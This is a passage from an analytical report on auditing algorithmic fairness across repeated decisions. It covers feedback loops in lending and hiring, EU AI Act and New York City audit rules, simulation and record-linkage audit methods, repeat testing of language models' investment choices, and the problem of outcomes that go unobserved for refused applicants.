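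Whether feedback matters depends on the system, so each one has to be checked. Three simple questions would help a regulator decide where to look: do the same people come back for later decisions, does a refusal change a person's income or record, and does the system learn only from the people it accepts? A lender that retrains on its own loans gives cause for concern on all three, while a ticket lottery with a fresh draw for every concert gives little on any of them.

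### Whether only the loop can reveal them

Auditors can find some harm from past decisions in a snapshot if they measure the right thing, so the claim that they can't find these effects without examining the loop is too strong. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a well-known case from 2019, in which researchers examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs, not their medical need. Health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers found this by comparing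 scores with illness, without modeling any feedback.

A snapshot can't reveal a harm that is missing from the round's data. It also can't reveal one that is recorded accurately, such as the low income of a courier who couldn't buy a van because a lender refused her. A survey or a credit registry might show that she has become poorer, but not why. Finding out whether the refusal was the cause requires comparing her over time with a similar applicant who got a loan, which amounts to examining the loop, so the premise is sound for harms of this kind.

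### Who can act on the result

Organisations do sometimes fix or drop a system after others expose its flaws. Narayanan's examples include Amazon, which scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and a British police force, which changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He adds that none of these changes would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

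Audits can also take a long time to bring about change. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race. According to Guillaud, Facebook kept insisting it had solved the problem while journalists and researchers kept finding new evidence of discrimination. In 2022 the company settled with the US Department of Justice, paid about $115,000, removed the feature responsible and accepted regular independent audits. Guillaud concludes that audits are slow and rarely cost companies much, but that nobody has found anything better. If a lender retrains its model every year, a six-year delay means six more rounds of decisions and data.

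Auditing a feedback loop also requires more access than auditing a single round of decisions. The auditor needs records that can be linked by person across several years, and information about people the system turned away. Companies often have no reason to keep such records unless the law requires it.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions feedback loops. The European Commission's original proposal, which Zhou and colleagues quote, required "appropriate mitigation measures" for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale and whose biased outputs become later inputs. Article 15 of the Act as adopted in 2024 is stricter. Developers must eliminate the risk of such bias or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any feedback loops that remain. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and school admissions.

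This clause doesn't seem to cover two kinds of feedback. The first occurs in systems that don't learn from new data. A lender with a fixed cut-off of 630 can still lower people's scores by refusing them, which can lead to further refusals. The second occurs when predictions are accurate. If an early refusal has made the courier poorer, her later low score may be correct, so it isn't obviously a biased output.

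Article 72 of the Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that it still complies with the Act's requirements, including Article 15. "Where relevant", they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which could include interactions between different employers' screening tools. The duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by police forces, although the best-known model of runaway feedback concerns police records.

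*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Provision | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Article 72, monitoring after sale | Applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date |
| Official guidance and a template for monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Article 15, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
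| Article 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Full compliance for high-risk systems meant for public authorities, including older ones | Due by 2 August 2030 |

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, lists the monitoring duty for AI in regulated products as in force since 2 August 2026. The duty can have little effect yet, because the provisions that define which systems are high-risk and the requirements that companies are supposed to monitor don't apply until the later dates. Except for systems meant for public authorities, the Act will cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count. If it doesn't, a lender could retrain a 2027 model on its own loans for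 years without coming under Article 15.

Companies also lack an official method for showing that they have dealt with a feedback loop. The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it follows certain European standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

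The 2026 amendments give officials and companies better means of examining a system. For systems under its direct supervision, the EU's AI Office can order a company to give it access and to keep relevant data, and it can appoint outside auditors. National bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain documents about other systems through the authorities that supervise the market. Companies that use high-risk systems, as well as those that supply them, may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect bias. But access to documents won't help an auditor much if the company never recorded what happened to the people it refused.

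New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is narrower. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest. The law sets no minimum ratio.

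The city's rules allow an auditor to pool past data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before. These yearly snapshot audits can miss a large gap at one employer, as the pymetrics study found when it separated the pooled data by position. An auditor with pooled records could also count the people whom every employer had rejected, but the law gives her no reason to, because the rules require only selection rates by group.

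### Taxes and welfare as an alternative

One objection is that auditors should check each round of decisions for discrimination and leave fairness over time to the state's tax and welfare systems. A person's prospects depend on the whole basic structure of society, and an auditor of one lender sees only a small part of it.

However, transfers can't restore value that a feedback loop has destroyed. Suppose a loan would raise the courier's earnings by $5,000 a year, and the lender refuses her for ten years because it never finds out that people like her repay. She loses $50,000. A government could tax other people and give her that amount, but society as a whole would still be $50,000 poorer than if the lender had discovered its mistake.

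The taxes may also never be enacted. Narayanan notes that redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States, but he also sees this as a warning about fairness rules. Advocates have sometimes presented such rules as mere enforcement of existing discrimination law, and he expects fierce resistance where the public doesn't accept the values behind them. The case for closed-loop audits is therefore strongest where they look for mistakes that leave nearly everyone worse off, such as refusing loans to people who would repay, and weaker where they would require a lender to make up for inequality that began elsewhere.

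### When nobody controls the loop

A single company may control only part of a feedback loop. If ten employers buy screening tools from the same vendor and all reject the same person, each employer has made one lawful decision and the vendor has only sold software. It may seem unfair to hold any of them responsible for the result.

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, answers this by drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Young used the term *structural injustice* for harm that arises when many people and institutions pursue their own goals, mostly within accepted rules. She argued that everyone who contributes to such a process shares responsibility for helping to change it, even if nobody is to blame. How much someone should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others.

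This gives the vendor and the employers different tasks. The vendor has the most power, because it holds every applicant's results and decides how long to reuse them. Employers can act together to demand a different policy. Rejected applicants have the greatest interest in change but little power, so they can mostly just organise and pressure the others.

Young explains who should help, but a regulator could hardly fine a company for falling short of a responsibility this broad. It can impose narrower duties, such as keeping records or giving them to an auditor. Article 72 imposes a duty of this kind by requiring suppliers to analyse interactions with other AI systems, but a supplier can usually see only its own data. An auditor would need records from competing vendors to find out how often a whole market rejects the same people, and a company can't demand those from its rivals.

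### Cost, delay and excuses

Closed-loop audits take longer than snapshot audits and need more data. A rough estimate of whether the extra work is worthwhile is

expected benefit = P(serious effect) × P(audit finds it) × P(someone fixes it) × harm avoided

where the second probability assumes that there is a serious effect, and the third that the audit has found it. Suppose that these probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.12. If a fix would prevent $10 million of harm, the audit is worth about $1.2 million, and if it would prevent $1 million, the audit is worth $120,000. An audit that cost an extra $300,000 would make sense only in the first case. Doubling the chance that someone acts on the result would double the value of the audit, so a regulator with a limited budget may do better to strengthen its powers than to improve its methods.

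The money might also do more good elsewhere. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo on a similar choice in welfare, between predicting more accurately who needs help most and helping more people. Under certain conditions, helping more people does more good. A bank with $300,000 to spend on fairness could likewise use it to lend to some applicants below its cut-off, and it would also learn from their repayments.

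A vague global standard could also excuse current discrimination. A lender with a 20-point gap between groups could say it forecasts that the gap will close by 2036. If the standard is a long-run average with no deadline, no evidence available today could prove the lender wrong.

American law already rejects one version of this excuse. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state used a written test that screened out a disproportionate number of Black candidates for promotion. It then promoted enough of those who passed that Black candidates did well overall. The Supreme Court held that this overall result was no defence to claims by the people the test had excluded.

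The simplest safeguard is to keep testing each round and add the closed-loop audit. Before the first round, the company should also have to state the period, the good and the largest gap it will allow. But a regulator who insists on both tests rules out policies like the separate cut-offs that closed the gap in Raab and Liu's simulation.

### A fair loop with the wrong goal

A system could pass a fairness audit in every round and over the whole period and still be one that nobody should use. Narayanan asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. A court that detains a defendant because of a risk score is still locking someone up for a crime that person has not committed. People have long disagreed about whether a state may do this, and twenty years of equal detention rates would not settle the question.

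Hiring tools raise a similar problem. Narayanan has called some of them elaborate random number generators. A tool that drew a new random number for each application would give everyone the same chance in every round and the same average in the long run, so it would pass both kinds of audit while giving employers no useful information. In his view, it would also demean applicants by making their prospects depend on performing for a machine. Employers mostly use such tests for low-paid work in shops and call centres, and rarely for the psychologists and engineers who design them. A fairness test of one system compares the people who go through it, so it can't detect that the burden falls mainly on people with low incomes.

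Narayanan thinks the question of whether algorithms can be fair has two meanings. One concerns an algorithm's statistical properties, and he thinks it is a category error to expect those to answer questions about justice. The other concerns the whole decision-making system, including the organisation, the people it decides about and the society around them. A closed-loop audit examines more of this system than a statistical test of the algorithm does, but a political choice remains. In 2016, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery, by its own account on grounds of cost and efficiency. In the areas that journalists examined, White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. An auditor could measure whether the choice widened the gap over time, but could not determine how much of a country's past injustice one retailer should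 have to repair, which Narayanan thinks is a matter for democratic politics.

Kasirzadeh's main example concerns Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company has driven up rents. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more. Under public pressure, the company helps distribute low-interest loans with an algorithm that satisfies equal opportunity, and announces that it has put social justice into practice. Mandy gets the maximum amount, which helps briefly, but she will probably end up with more debt than she can repay.

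This example partly supports closed-loop audits, since an auditor who followed borrowers for several years would find the debts. But the debts come from the rents, and an auditor of the lending algorithm would have no reason to examine the company's effect on housing and no power to change it. She might recommend smaller loans, which would improve the borrowers' repayment records but leave Mandy without a home.

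Ragnedda and Ruiu propose adding a "power test" of four questions to audits of consequential systems: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who receives the benefits and bears the errors, and who can contest the decision. A closed-loop audit could help answer the third, because it follows what happens to people after the decision. The other three concern the people and contracts behind the system, so outcome data would not answer them.

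The health-care algorithm shows why the definition of the problem matters. Suppose auditors had taken cost as the good and followed patients for ten years. If average spending on Black and white patients had been equal, the system would have met a standard of equal long-run averages, even if Black patients had been sicker throughout and needed more care. Ragnedda and Ruiu would require an audit to name whoever chose the objective, list the alternatives considered and explain why a proxy such as cost represents the underlying aim.

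Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest building these questions into existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews, without a new agency. Documentation alone might not change much. A health system could record that it chose cost because the data were easy to obtain, and then carry on as before. They also want the people a system will affect to have a say in its objectives before deployment. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment encourages their participation only "where appropriate".

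## How closed-loop audits are done, and what they have found

Researchers have proposed more audits of whole systems than they have carried out. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed audits of how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents, mostly from database searches in November 2024, and kept 58. Nearly two thirds of these proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Twenty concerned healthcare, seven hiring and three finance. Few of the measures targeted risks that arise from combining parts or from putting a system into its environment, where feedback begins.

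Four methods now have working examples: simulating the loop, testing a mathematical model of it, following a real system's records from end to end, and repeating the same test later. The first two examine the loop itself, but only in a model. The last two examine systems in actual use. On their own, though, they are only observational, so they can show that fairness changed over time but not whether the system's earlier decisions caused the change.

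### Simulating the loop

FairSense, the simulation tool that She and colleagues built, works in five steps:

1. The developer describes the system, meaning a predictive model and a rule that turns its predictions into decisions.
2. The developer describes the environment, using a dataset of people and a partly random rule for how each decision changes them. A default might lower a credit score by 30 points on average, for example, but by more for some people.
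3. The developer lists the settings to try. Some are design choices, such as the lending rule, and others are facts nobody is sure of, such as the cost of a default.
4. For each combination of settings, FairSense simulates many rounds and records what happens. One such record is a *trace*. It repeats the simulation until the average score of the traces is stable.
5. FairSense scores the traces and uses regression to rank the settings by how much they affect the score.

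One score is the average increase in unfairness. If F(sᵢ) is the unfairness at step i, such as the gap in approval rates, a trace with k steps scores

[F(s₁) + F(s₂) + … + F(sₖ)] / k − F(s₁)

A lender whose gap is 0, 5, 10, 10 and 15 points over five years has an average gap of 8. Subtracting the starting gap of 0 gives a score of 8. The other main score, the maximum increase, uses the largest gap instead of the average and gives 15. A lender with a gap of 20 points every year scores zero on both. The scores measure worsening, so an auditor also has to report the starting gap.

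She and colleagues tried the tool on three systems. One is an opioid risk score that American doctors see when they prescribe painkillers. A patient who gets too little medication may visit more doctors, which can raise the score further.

| Case | Combinations of settings | Traces | Average unfairness, first step to last | Most influential setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans, Black and white applicants | 768 | 6,844 | Up by 3.2% | Whether the lender maximises profit or satisfies equal opportunity |
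| Opioid risk scores, men and women | 168 | 1,780 | From 0.25% to 2.86% | Type of predictive model |
| Police patrols, by district | 105 | 2,304 | From 0.7% to 21.5% | Share of crime discovered outside predicted hot spots |

In lending, the choice of rule accounted for about 77% of the variation in long-term unfairness, and the gap in approval rates grew less under the profit-maximising lender. This may be partly because of how the results were scored, since a lender that starts with a wide gap has less room to get worse. The number of points a borrower lost by defaulting accounted for only about 1% of the variation, but She and colleagues tried losses of 16 to 40 points, far below the 150 that Liu and colleagues assumed, so the size of the loss could still matter a great deal.

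They didn't check the simulations against real outcomes. Deploying every design on real people would be very difficult and, as they say, ethically questionable. They point out that their results agree with Liu and colleagues on lending and with Ensign and colleagues on policing, but this is weak support because they took some of their assumptions about the environment from those same studies.

*Simulating Eutopia* describes a newer lending simulator in which approvals and refusals also affect who applies next. When the simulated lender aimed for equal opportunity, it met the target early and then behaved like a profit-maximiser. Between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the lender aimed for equal average wealth across groups, nearly everyone got a loan, and one version of this lender closed the wealth gap while keeping two thirds of the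 highest possible profit. The simulator favours generous lending, though, because a default costs the lender money but leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged. Lending to nearly everyone could look much worse in a model where defaults hurt borrowers.

### Testing whether the start matters

A simulation covers a limited number of rounds, but equal impact requires long-run averages that don't depend on where the system started. The software in *humancompatible.interconnect* tests for this. The user has to supply a model of every part of the loop. For a lender, these parts would be:

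- a target, such as a share of loans repaid, and the range of values it might take
- the rule by which the system turns a missed target into its next decision, such as a new cut-off
- the borrowers, including how many there are of each type, how they might respond to a cut-off and the probability of each response
- the way the lender combines or delays the responses before it uses them

The software then runs simulations to estimate C, the average factor by which one round multiplies the distance between two starting situations. The system passes if C is below 1 for every pair, a condition called contraction on average.

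Suppose borrowers respond in one of two equally likely ways, one multiplying the distance by 0.7 and the other by 1.1. The average is 0.9, so the system passes, even though half the rounds move the two situations further apart. If the multipliers are 0.6 and 1.5, the average is 1.05 and the system fails. But one round of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so the distance shrinks in the long run. A system that passes is therefore guaranteed to shrink the distance in the long run, but a system that fails may shrink it too.

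The published examples are demonstrations that use no real data. In one, a system steers two groups of 20 simulated people who respond differently, and the software estimates where the loop's signals settle after 100 rounds. Another links two systems, as on a ride-hailing platform where one offers incentives to drivers and the other to passengers.

The method has several limits. It assumes that people don't influence one another except by reacting to what the system announces, so it doesn't cover the communities in Raab and Liu's model, where people copy successful neighbours. Because the test for C needs smooth responses and a lender's decisions jump between yes and no, the user may need the alternative test based on a graph of possible states. Methods with a guaranteed error bound can handle neural networks with depths and widths in the hundreds, but those that handle larger networks give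 no such guarantee. Every result also depends on the response probabilities, and a lender knows least about the people it has refused.

### Following records from end to end

The audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, used real decisions. In *Applied and Filtered*, the auditing firm Eticas examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Eticas divided the process into seven stages. An employer sends a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to a staff member, who chooses search terms. A commercial platform called TalentClue searches the candidates and returns a list. The staff member draws up a shortlist, and the employer decides.

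Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Eticas then compared the groups' chances of reaching the shortlist within each type of job. A ratio below 0.8 between those chances fails the four-fifths rule.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
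| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The differences in the better-paid and full-time jobs are statistically significant (p < 0.001 for each). Among people aged 46 to 55, the shortlisting rate was 10.4% for women and 13.3% for men. In property and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched by the search but 14.6% of the shortlist. In healthcare, women's share rose by 4.9 percentage points between the two stages, and 15 sectors showed no significant change. The vacancies matched to women paid on average €1,147 a year less than those matched to men, and they paid less in 15 of 20 sectors.

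Some of the more dramatic figures are based on very few people or may reflect gaps in the records. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist 3.5% of the time (about ten of only 285 records), compared with 11.9% for men. The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group is 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or someone may have removed their records when cleaning the data.

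The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so the result of a snapshot audit would have depended largely on the year it was done. Over the same years, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points, so something else narrowed it further. Eticas could not tell whether women were getting fairer treatment or the mix of candidates and vacancies had changed.

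The audit also couldn't identify which stage caused the disparities. The records had no information on skills or work experience, and 24% lacked the candidate's gender. The platform let staff filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not record when they did so. The vendor kept its matching method secret from the agency and the auditors.

The audit compared groups by stage and by year. It did not follow individuals to see whether missing a shortlist in 2018 hurt their chances in 2020. The agency also didn't collect data on what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer. The audit therefore covered five years but did not examine the feedback loop, although linking the records by person would have brought it much closer to doing so.

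### Repeating the same test

Records from a working system reflect changes in both the software and the people it judges. An auditor can isolate changes in the software by giving it identical test cases at different times. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, did this with language models from five providers. Each model received a start-up pitch and a short founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles varied only in name, pronouns and university. Facchini paired each of 36 names with each of six universities and submitted the resulting 216 profiles 25 times each per run. The three waves, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, totalled 248,400 calls.

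By the second wave, only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way under the same name. Facchini used identical prompts, but the model's preferences had changed. In 2025 it gave founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua €16,950 more on average than founders from less prestigious universities in the same countries, and in 2026 the difference was €12,966. Its preference for founders with French names over those with white American names disappeared.

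A joint test of nine such effects found a significant change (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test, which allowed for the small number of names. The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for a change in any one bias. A repeat five weeks later helps rule out ordinary variation. The university effect hardly changed in those five weeks, and its change over the previous year was about ten times as large. For three of the other eight effects, the one-year change was less than twice the five-week change, so those changes may be noise.

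Other models changed too. Claude Fable 5.1 showed a stronger preference for elite universities after only five weeks. DeepSeek's new model showed this preference more in which founders it funded and less in how much it gave them. The old model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one did so 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, the elite advantage fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

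The direction of the preference was much more stable than its size. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs on the original pitch. Facchini uses this preference to test how long an audit result lasts and doesn't claim that it is unfair, since a prestigious degree might predict success. The providers' published notice periods for withdrawing a model ranged from none to six months, and in October 2026 Google began answering requests for one Gemini model with a newer model under the old name.

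Facchini formed the hypotheses about change over time after collecting the first two waves, and the 2025 records don't show which model answered. The founders were invented, so no decision affected anyone or returned to the model as data. The study still shows what a supplier can change without telling its customers. An auditor of a lender that buys its model would need a test like this to avoid blaming feedback for a change the supplier made.

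### Auditing a model that keeps changing

If a company updates its model every year, an auditor could try to predict which updates would leave the audit result unchanged. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose a method for demographic parity. The auditor gets a sample of the current model's decisions and a description of the models the company might switch to, then estimates the gap between groups and looks for replacement models with the same gap, within a set tolerance. Ajarra and Basu call the full set of matching models the "prospect class".

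The guarantee can require a lot of data. If the company might choose among 1,000 models, finding one with a matching gap, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence, takes roughly 22,000 decisions by Ajarra and Basu's formula, and about 86,000 if the tolerance is 5 points. These are worst-case figures. In tests that replaced a simple model with a neural network or a random forest, 1,000 decisions gave an error of about 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 on data about school pupils.

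The method preserves whatever gap the lender's model has, so if that gap is 20 points, the approved replacements have about the same one. The guarantee also assumes that the population stays the same. If earlier refusals have changed who applies, a model from the approved set can produce a different gap.

A company might instead claim that its updates have made decisions fairer. Ceross and Zhu (2026) studied how to check such claims in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. In each period, the auditor runs the updated model and a saved copy of the original on the same new cases, whose true outcomes are known. For each model, the auditor measures the size of the gap between groups, such as the gap in approval rates among people who would repay. The auditor then subtracts the original model's gap from the updated model's and averages the difference over all periods. A negative average means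 updating reduced the gap.

It is hard to estimate how much an update widens the gap between groups, because random error makes small gaps seem larger. In Ceross and Zhu's example, the original model treats two groups equally and an update creates a 5-point gap. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, the original appears to have a gap of about 2 points by chance alone. The estimated increase is therefore about 3 points on average instead of 5, and averaging over more periods doesn't correct this underestimate.

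They also simulated 2,000 audits in which they knew the true answer. They counted an audit as conclusive if its 95% interval showed a reduction, an increase or practically no change, using a margin of half a percentage point. Two common ways of constructing the interval gave very different results on the same data.

| Type of interval | Contained the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive |
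| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

The basic interval gave more answers, but about one in ten was wrong, compared with about one in 27 for the percentile interval. In 13 of the wrong audits, it showed a reduction that had not happened. A company that could choose its method after seeing the data could easily claim progress. Ceross and Zhu also want auditors to report each group's results separately, because a gap can shrink when the better-off group does worse.

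Both methods concern changes to the model. Ceross and Zhu note that if a model's decisions alter later outcomes, working out the model's effects requires further assumptions.

### An audit plan for the lender

The lender from the first section uses a cut-off score of 630 and retrains every year on its own loans. None of the methods above is enough for this lender alone, but it can combine them. A real lender would need thousands of applicants to do this, and the ten in the first section are only an illustration.

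1. **State the claim before the first round.** The lender names the decisions, the period, the good and the largest gap it will accept. For example, over five years, approval rates for groups A and B should differ by at most 10 points in any year and 5 on average, counting gaps in either direction. Credit scores a year after each decision should also not drift apart.

2. **List the ways a decision can return to the system.** For this lender, they are falling credit scores, applicants who stop applying, training data that cover only borrowers, and refusals that leave people poorer. Each of these needs its own measurement.

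3. **Keep records that link the rounds.** For every applicant, including those it refuses, the lender stores the score, the decision, the version of the model and any later application. It also saves a working copy of each year's model. With the applicants' consent, a credit registry could supply later scores for the people it refused.

4. **Test every round and watch for drift.** The lender checks approval rates each month, overall and by branch, loan size and stage of the process. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, describes an alarm that adds up small excesses over time. It tolerates a gap of 11 points, adds anything above that to a running total, and sounds when the total passes 10. A gap of 13 points every month would trigger it in the sixth month, and a gap of 25 points would trigger it at once. Narla tested the alarm only on simulated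 drift, so the lender should adjust the settings to its own data. It should also count the people who have stopped applying, because no approval rate includes them.

5. **Separate changes in the model from changes in the applicants.** Each year, the lender runs the new model and the saved original on the same applicants. Suppose the defaults in the first year cost B2 and B3 60 points each. In the second year, the original cut-off of 630 approves three people in five from group A and one in five from group B, a gap of 40 points. Suppose the retrained model lowers the cut-off to 610, which also admits B4. The gap is now 20 points. A snapshot shows only a rise from 0 to 20, while the comparison shows that changes in the applicants added 40 points and retraining removed 20. If the lender buys its model, it should also run a fixed set of invented applications every month to detect changes by the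 supplier.

6. **Lend to a few people below the cut-off, chosen at random.** This shows whether people like B4 repay. Following them alongside similar applicants who were refused shows what a refusal does to someone's later score and income. This step gives the most direct evidence about the loop, and the sums at risk can be small.

7. **Simulate the remaining years.** The lender puts the measured effects of repayment, default and refusal into a simulator such as FairSense, and tries a range of values for whatever it couldn't measure. Before relying on the forecast, it should use the first two years' data to predict the third and compare the prediction with what happened. It can also start the simulation twice, with a particular applicant accepted in one version and refused in the other. If her average chances still differ after 20 simulated years, the first decision has a lasting effect.

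8. **Decide in advance who must act, and when.** An alarm, a new model or a failed forecast should each lead to a fresh audit by someone outside the lending team. The lender should fix its statistical method and its margin beforehand, and claim an improvement only if the whole interval lies beyond the margin. If the audit finds that refusals are driving the gap, the lender can make more trial loans, invite people it wrongly refused to apply again, or stop retraining on its own loans alone until the data improve.

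## What makes fairness hard to measure at system scale

The audit plan includes a few loans to people below the cut-off, because the lender would otherwise never learn whether they would repay. Even a willing lender with good records faces this problem and several others. More data or wider access to records would solve some of them, but others depend on decisions that people have to make however much data they have.

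### Applicants the lender refused

*Selective labels* are outcomes that a decision-maker observes only for people who received a particular decision. A lender, for example, sees repayment or default only among the people it approved. It can still check demographic parity, which compares approval rates, but it can't check equal opportunity without knowing which of the people it refused would have repaid.

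One shortcut is to measure the gap only among borrowers. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that a zero gap among borrowers doesn't guarantee a zero gap overall, and that the shortcut is useless for equal opportunity. Every borrower got a loan, so the approval rate among borrowers who repaid is 100% in every group. In the first year under the lender's cut-off, the shortcut would show no gap. The true gap was 50 points, because B4 would have repaid but didn't get a loan.

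Lenders can instead predict the missing outcomes, a practice that *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes under the name "reject inference". Prediction errors then distort the measured gap. For the gap between the shares of each group that would repay,

measured gap = true gap + r_A ε_A − r_B ε_B

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and ε is how far its predictions overstate repayment among those people. Suppose the lender refuses 40% of group A and 60% of group B, and overstates repayment by 10 points in group A and 20 in group B. The errors add 4 points and subtract 12. If group A's true repayment rate is 8 points higher, the lender will measure no gap at all.

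*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* estimates the errors from borrowers who resemble the people refused. If the lender accepts one in ten people of a certain kind, each of those borrowers stands in for nine refused applicants. The method requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of person the lender might refuse had some chance of a loan under its current or earlier rules. A lender that has always used a cut-off of 630 has no borrowers who scored 600, so it has no data for estimating errors at that score. The method also assumes that people's responses to decisions don't change over time.

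The paper builds this estimate into a learning algorithm called SELLF, which is penalized when the people it refuses become too unlike those it accepts. The researchers tested it in simulations that started from real data, so they knew the outcomes they hid from the algorithm. The target was a gap of at most 5 points.

| Simulation | Measure | Gap when the algorithm ignores fairness | Gap under SELLF | Gap when a fairness algorithm has every outcome |
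| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending, from American credit scores | Equal opportunity | 38 points | 5 points or less | 5 points |
| Bail, from COMPAS data | Equal accuracy | 9 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| School admissions, from a Brazilian exam | Equal shares qualified | 15 points | 12 points | 12 points |

In the lending simulation, three algorithms that measured fairness only among borrowers left gaps of 30 to 41 points, about as large as if they had ignored fairness. SELLF closed most of the gap, but starting from 1,000 units of money it gained about 250, compared with 625 for the algorithm that ignored fairness. In school admissions, no algorithm met the target, partly because decisions had less effect on who was qualified.

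Missing outcomes can also make a bad model look good. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) simulated a lender whose starting data included no one from one group who had repaid. The lender refused everyone in that group, 15% of the population, in every round, despite retraining. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter. On the data the lender had collected, its model scored 0.811, compared with 0.795 for a model that had started from representative data. On the whole population, the scores were 0.660 and 0.756, so a lender relying on its own records would have chosen the worse model.

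Errors in the records can shut out a group in the same way. If 70 of 100 borrowers in a group repay but the records list 40% of those repayments as defaults, only 42 appear to have repaid. A lender that requires a better than even chance of repayment will then refuse everyone in the group, so there will be no later loans to correct the mistake.

Missing outcomes can make a disadvantaged group look either better or worse than it is. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a hiring manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants. The few who get jobs are better than average in ways the records miss, so an algorithm trained on their outcomes will overrate other Black applicants with similar records.

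Without assumptions about the refused applicants, the auditor can only calculate a range. If a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants and 54 of them repay, anywhere from none to all of the other 40 might have repaid, so the lender's approval rate among people who would repay is between 57% and 100%. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show that an auditor can sometimes still find a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This holds when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means demographic parity.

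To get one figure instead of a range, researchers assume overlap and that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that people with the same recorded features repay at the same rate whether or not they got a loan. The second assumption fails if loan officers act on impressions they don't write down. Researchers can sometimes get around this problem in court data. According to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the nearly random assignment of bail judges to measure discrimination. Judges who receive cases at random see similar defendants, so the people a lenient judge releases provide evidence about those a strict judge detains.

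A lender has no such judges, so it must rely on trial loans. Chien and colleagues warn that approving people at random can harm them, for example by ruining their credit. They also tested *recourse*, which means telling refused applicants what they could change to get a loan. This worked best when the change, such as a higher income, affected repayment and not just the score.

### People who stop applying

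When B4 and B5 stopped applying, the lender's gap in equal opportunity closed even though it made no additional loans. A gap in approval rates can close in the same way. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. If 30 of the rejected applicants from group B don't apply the next year and nothing else changes, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 3.

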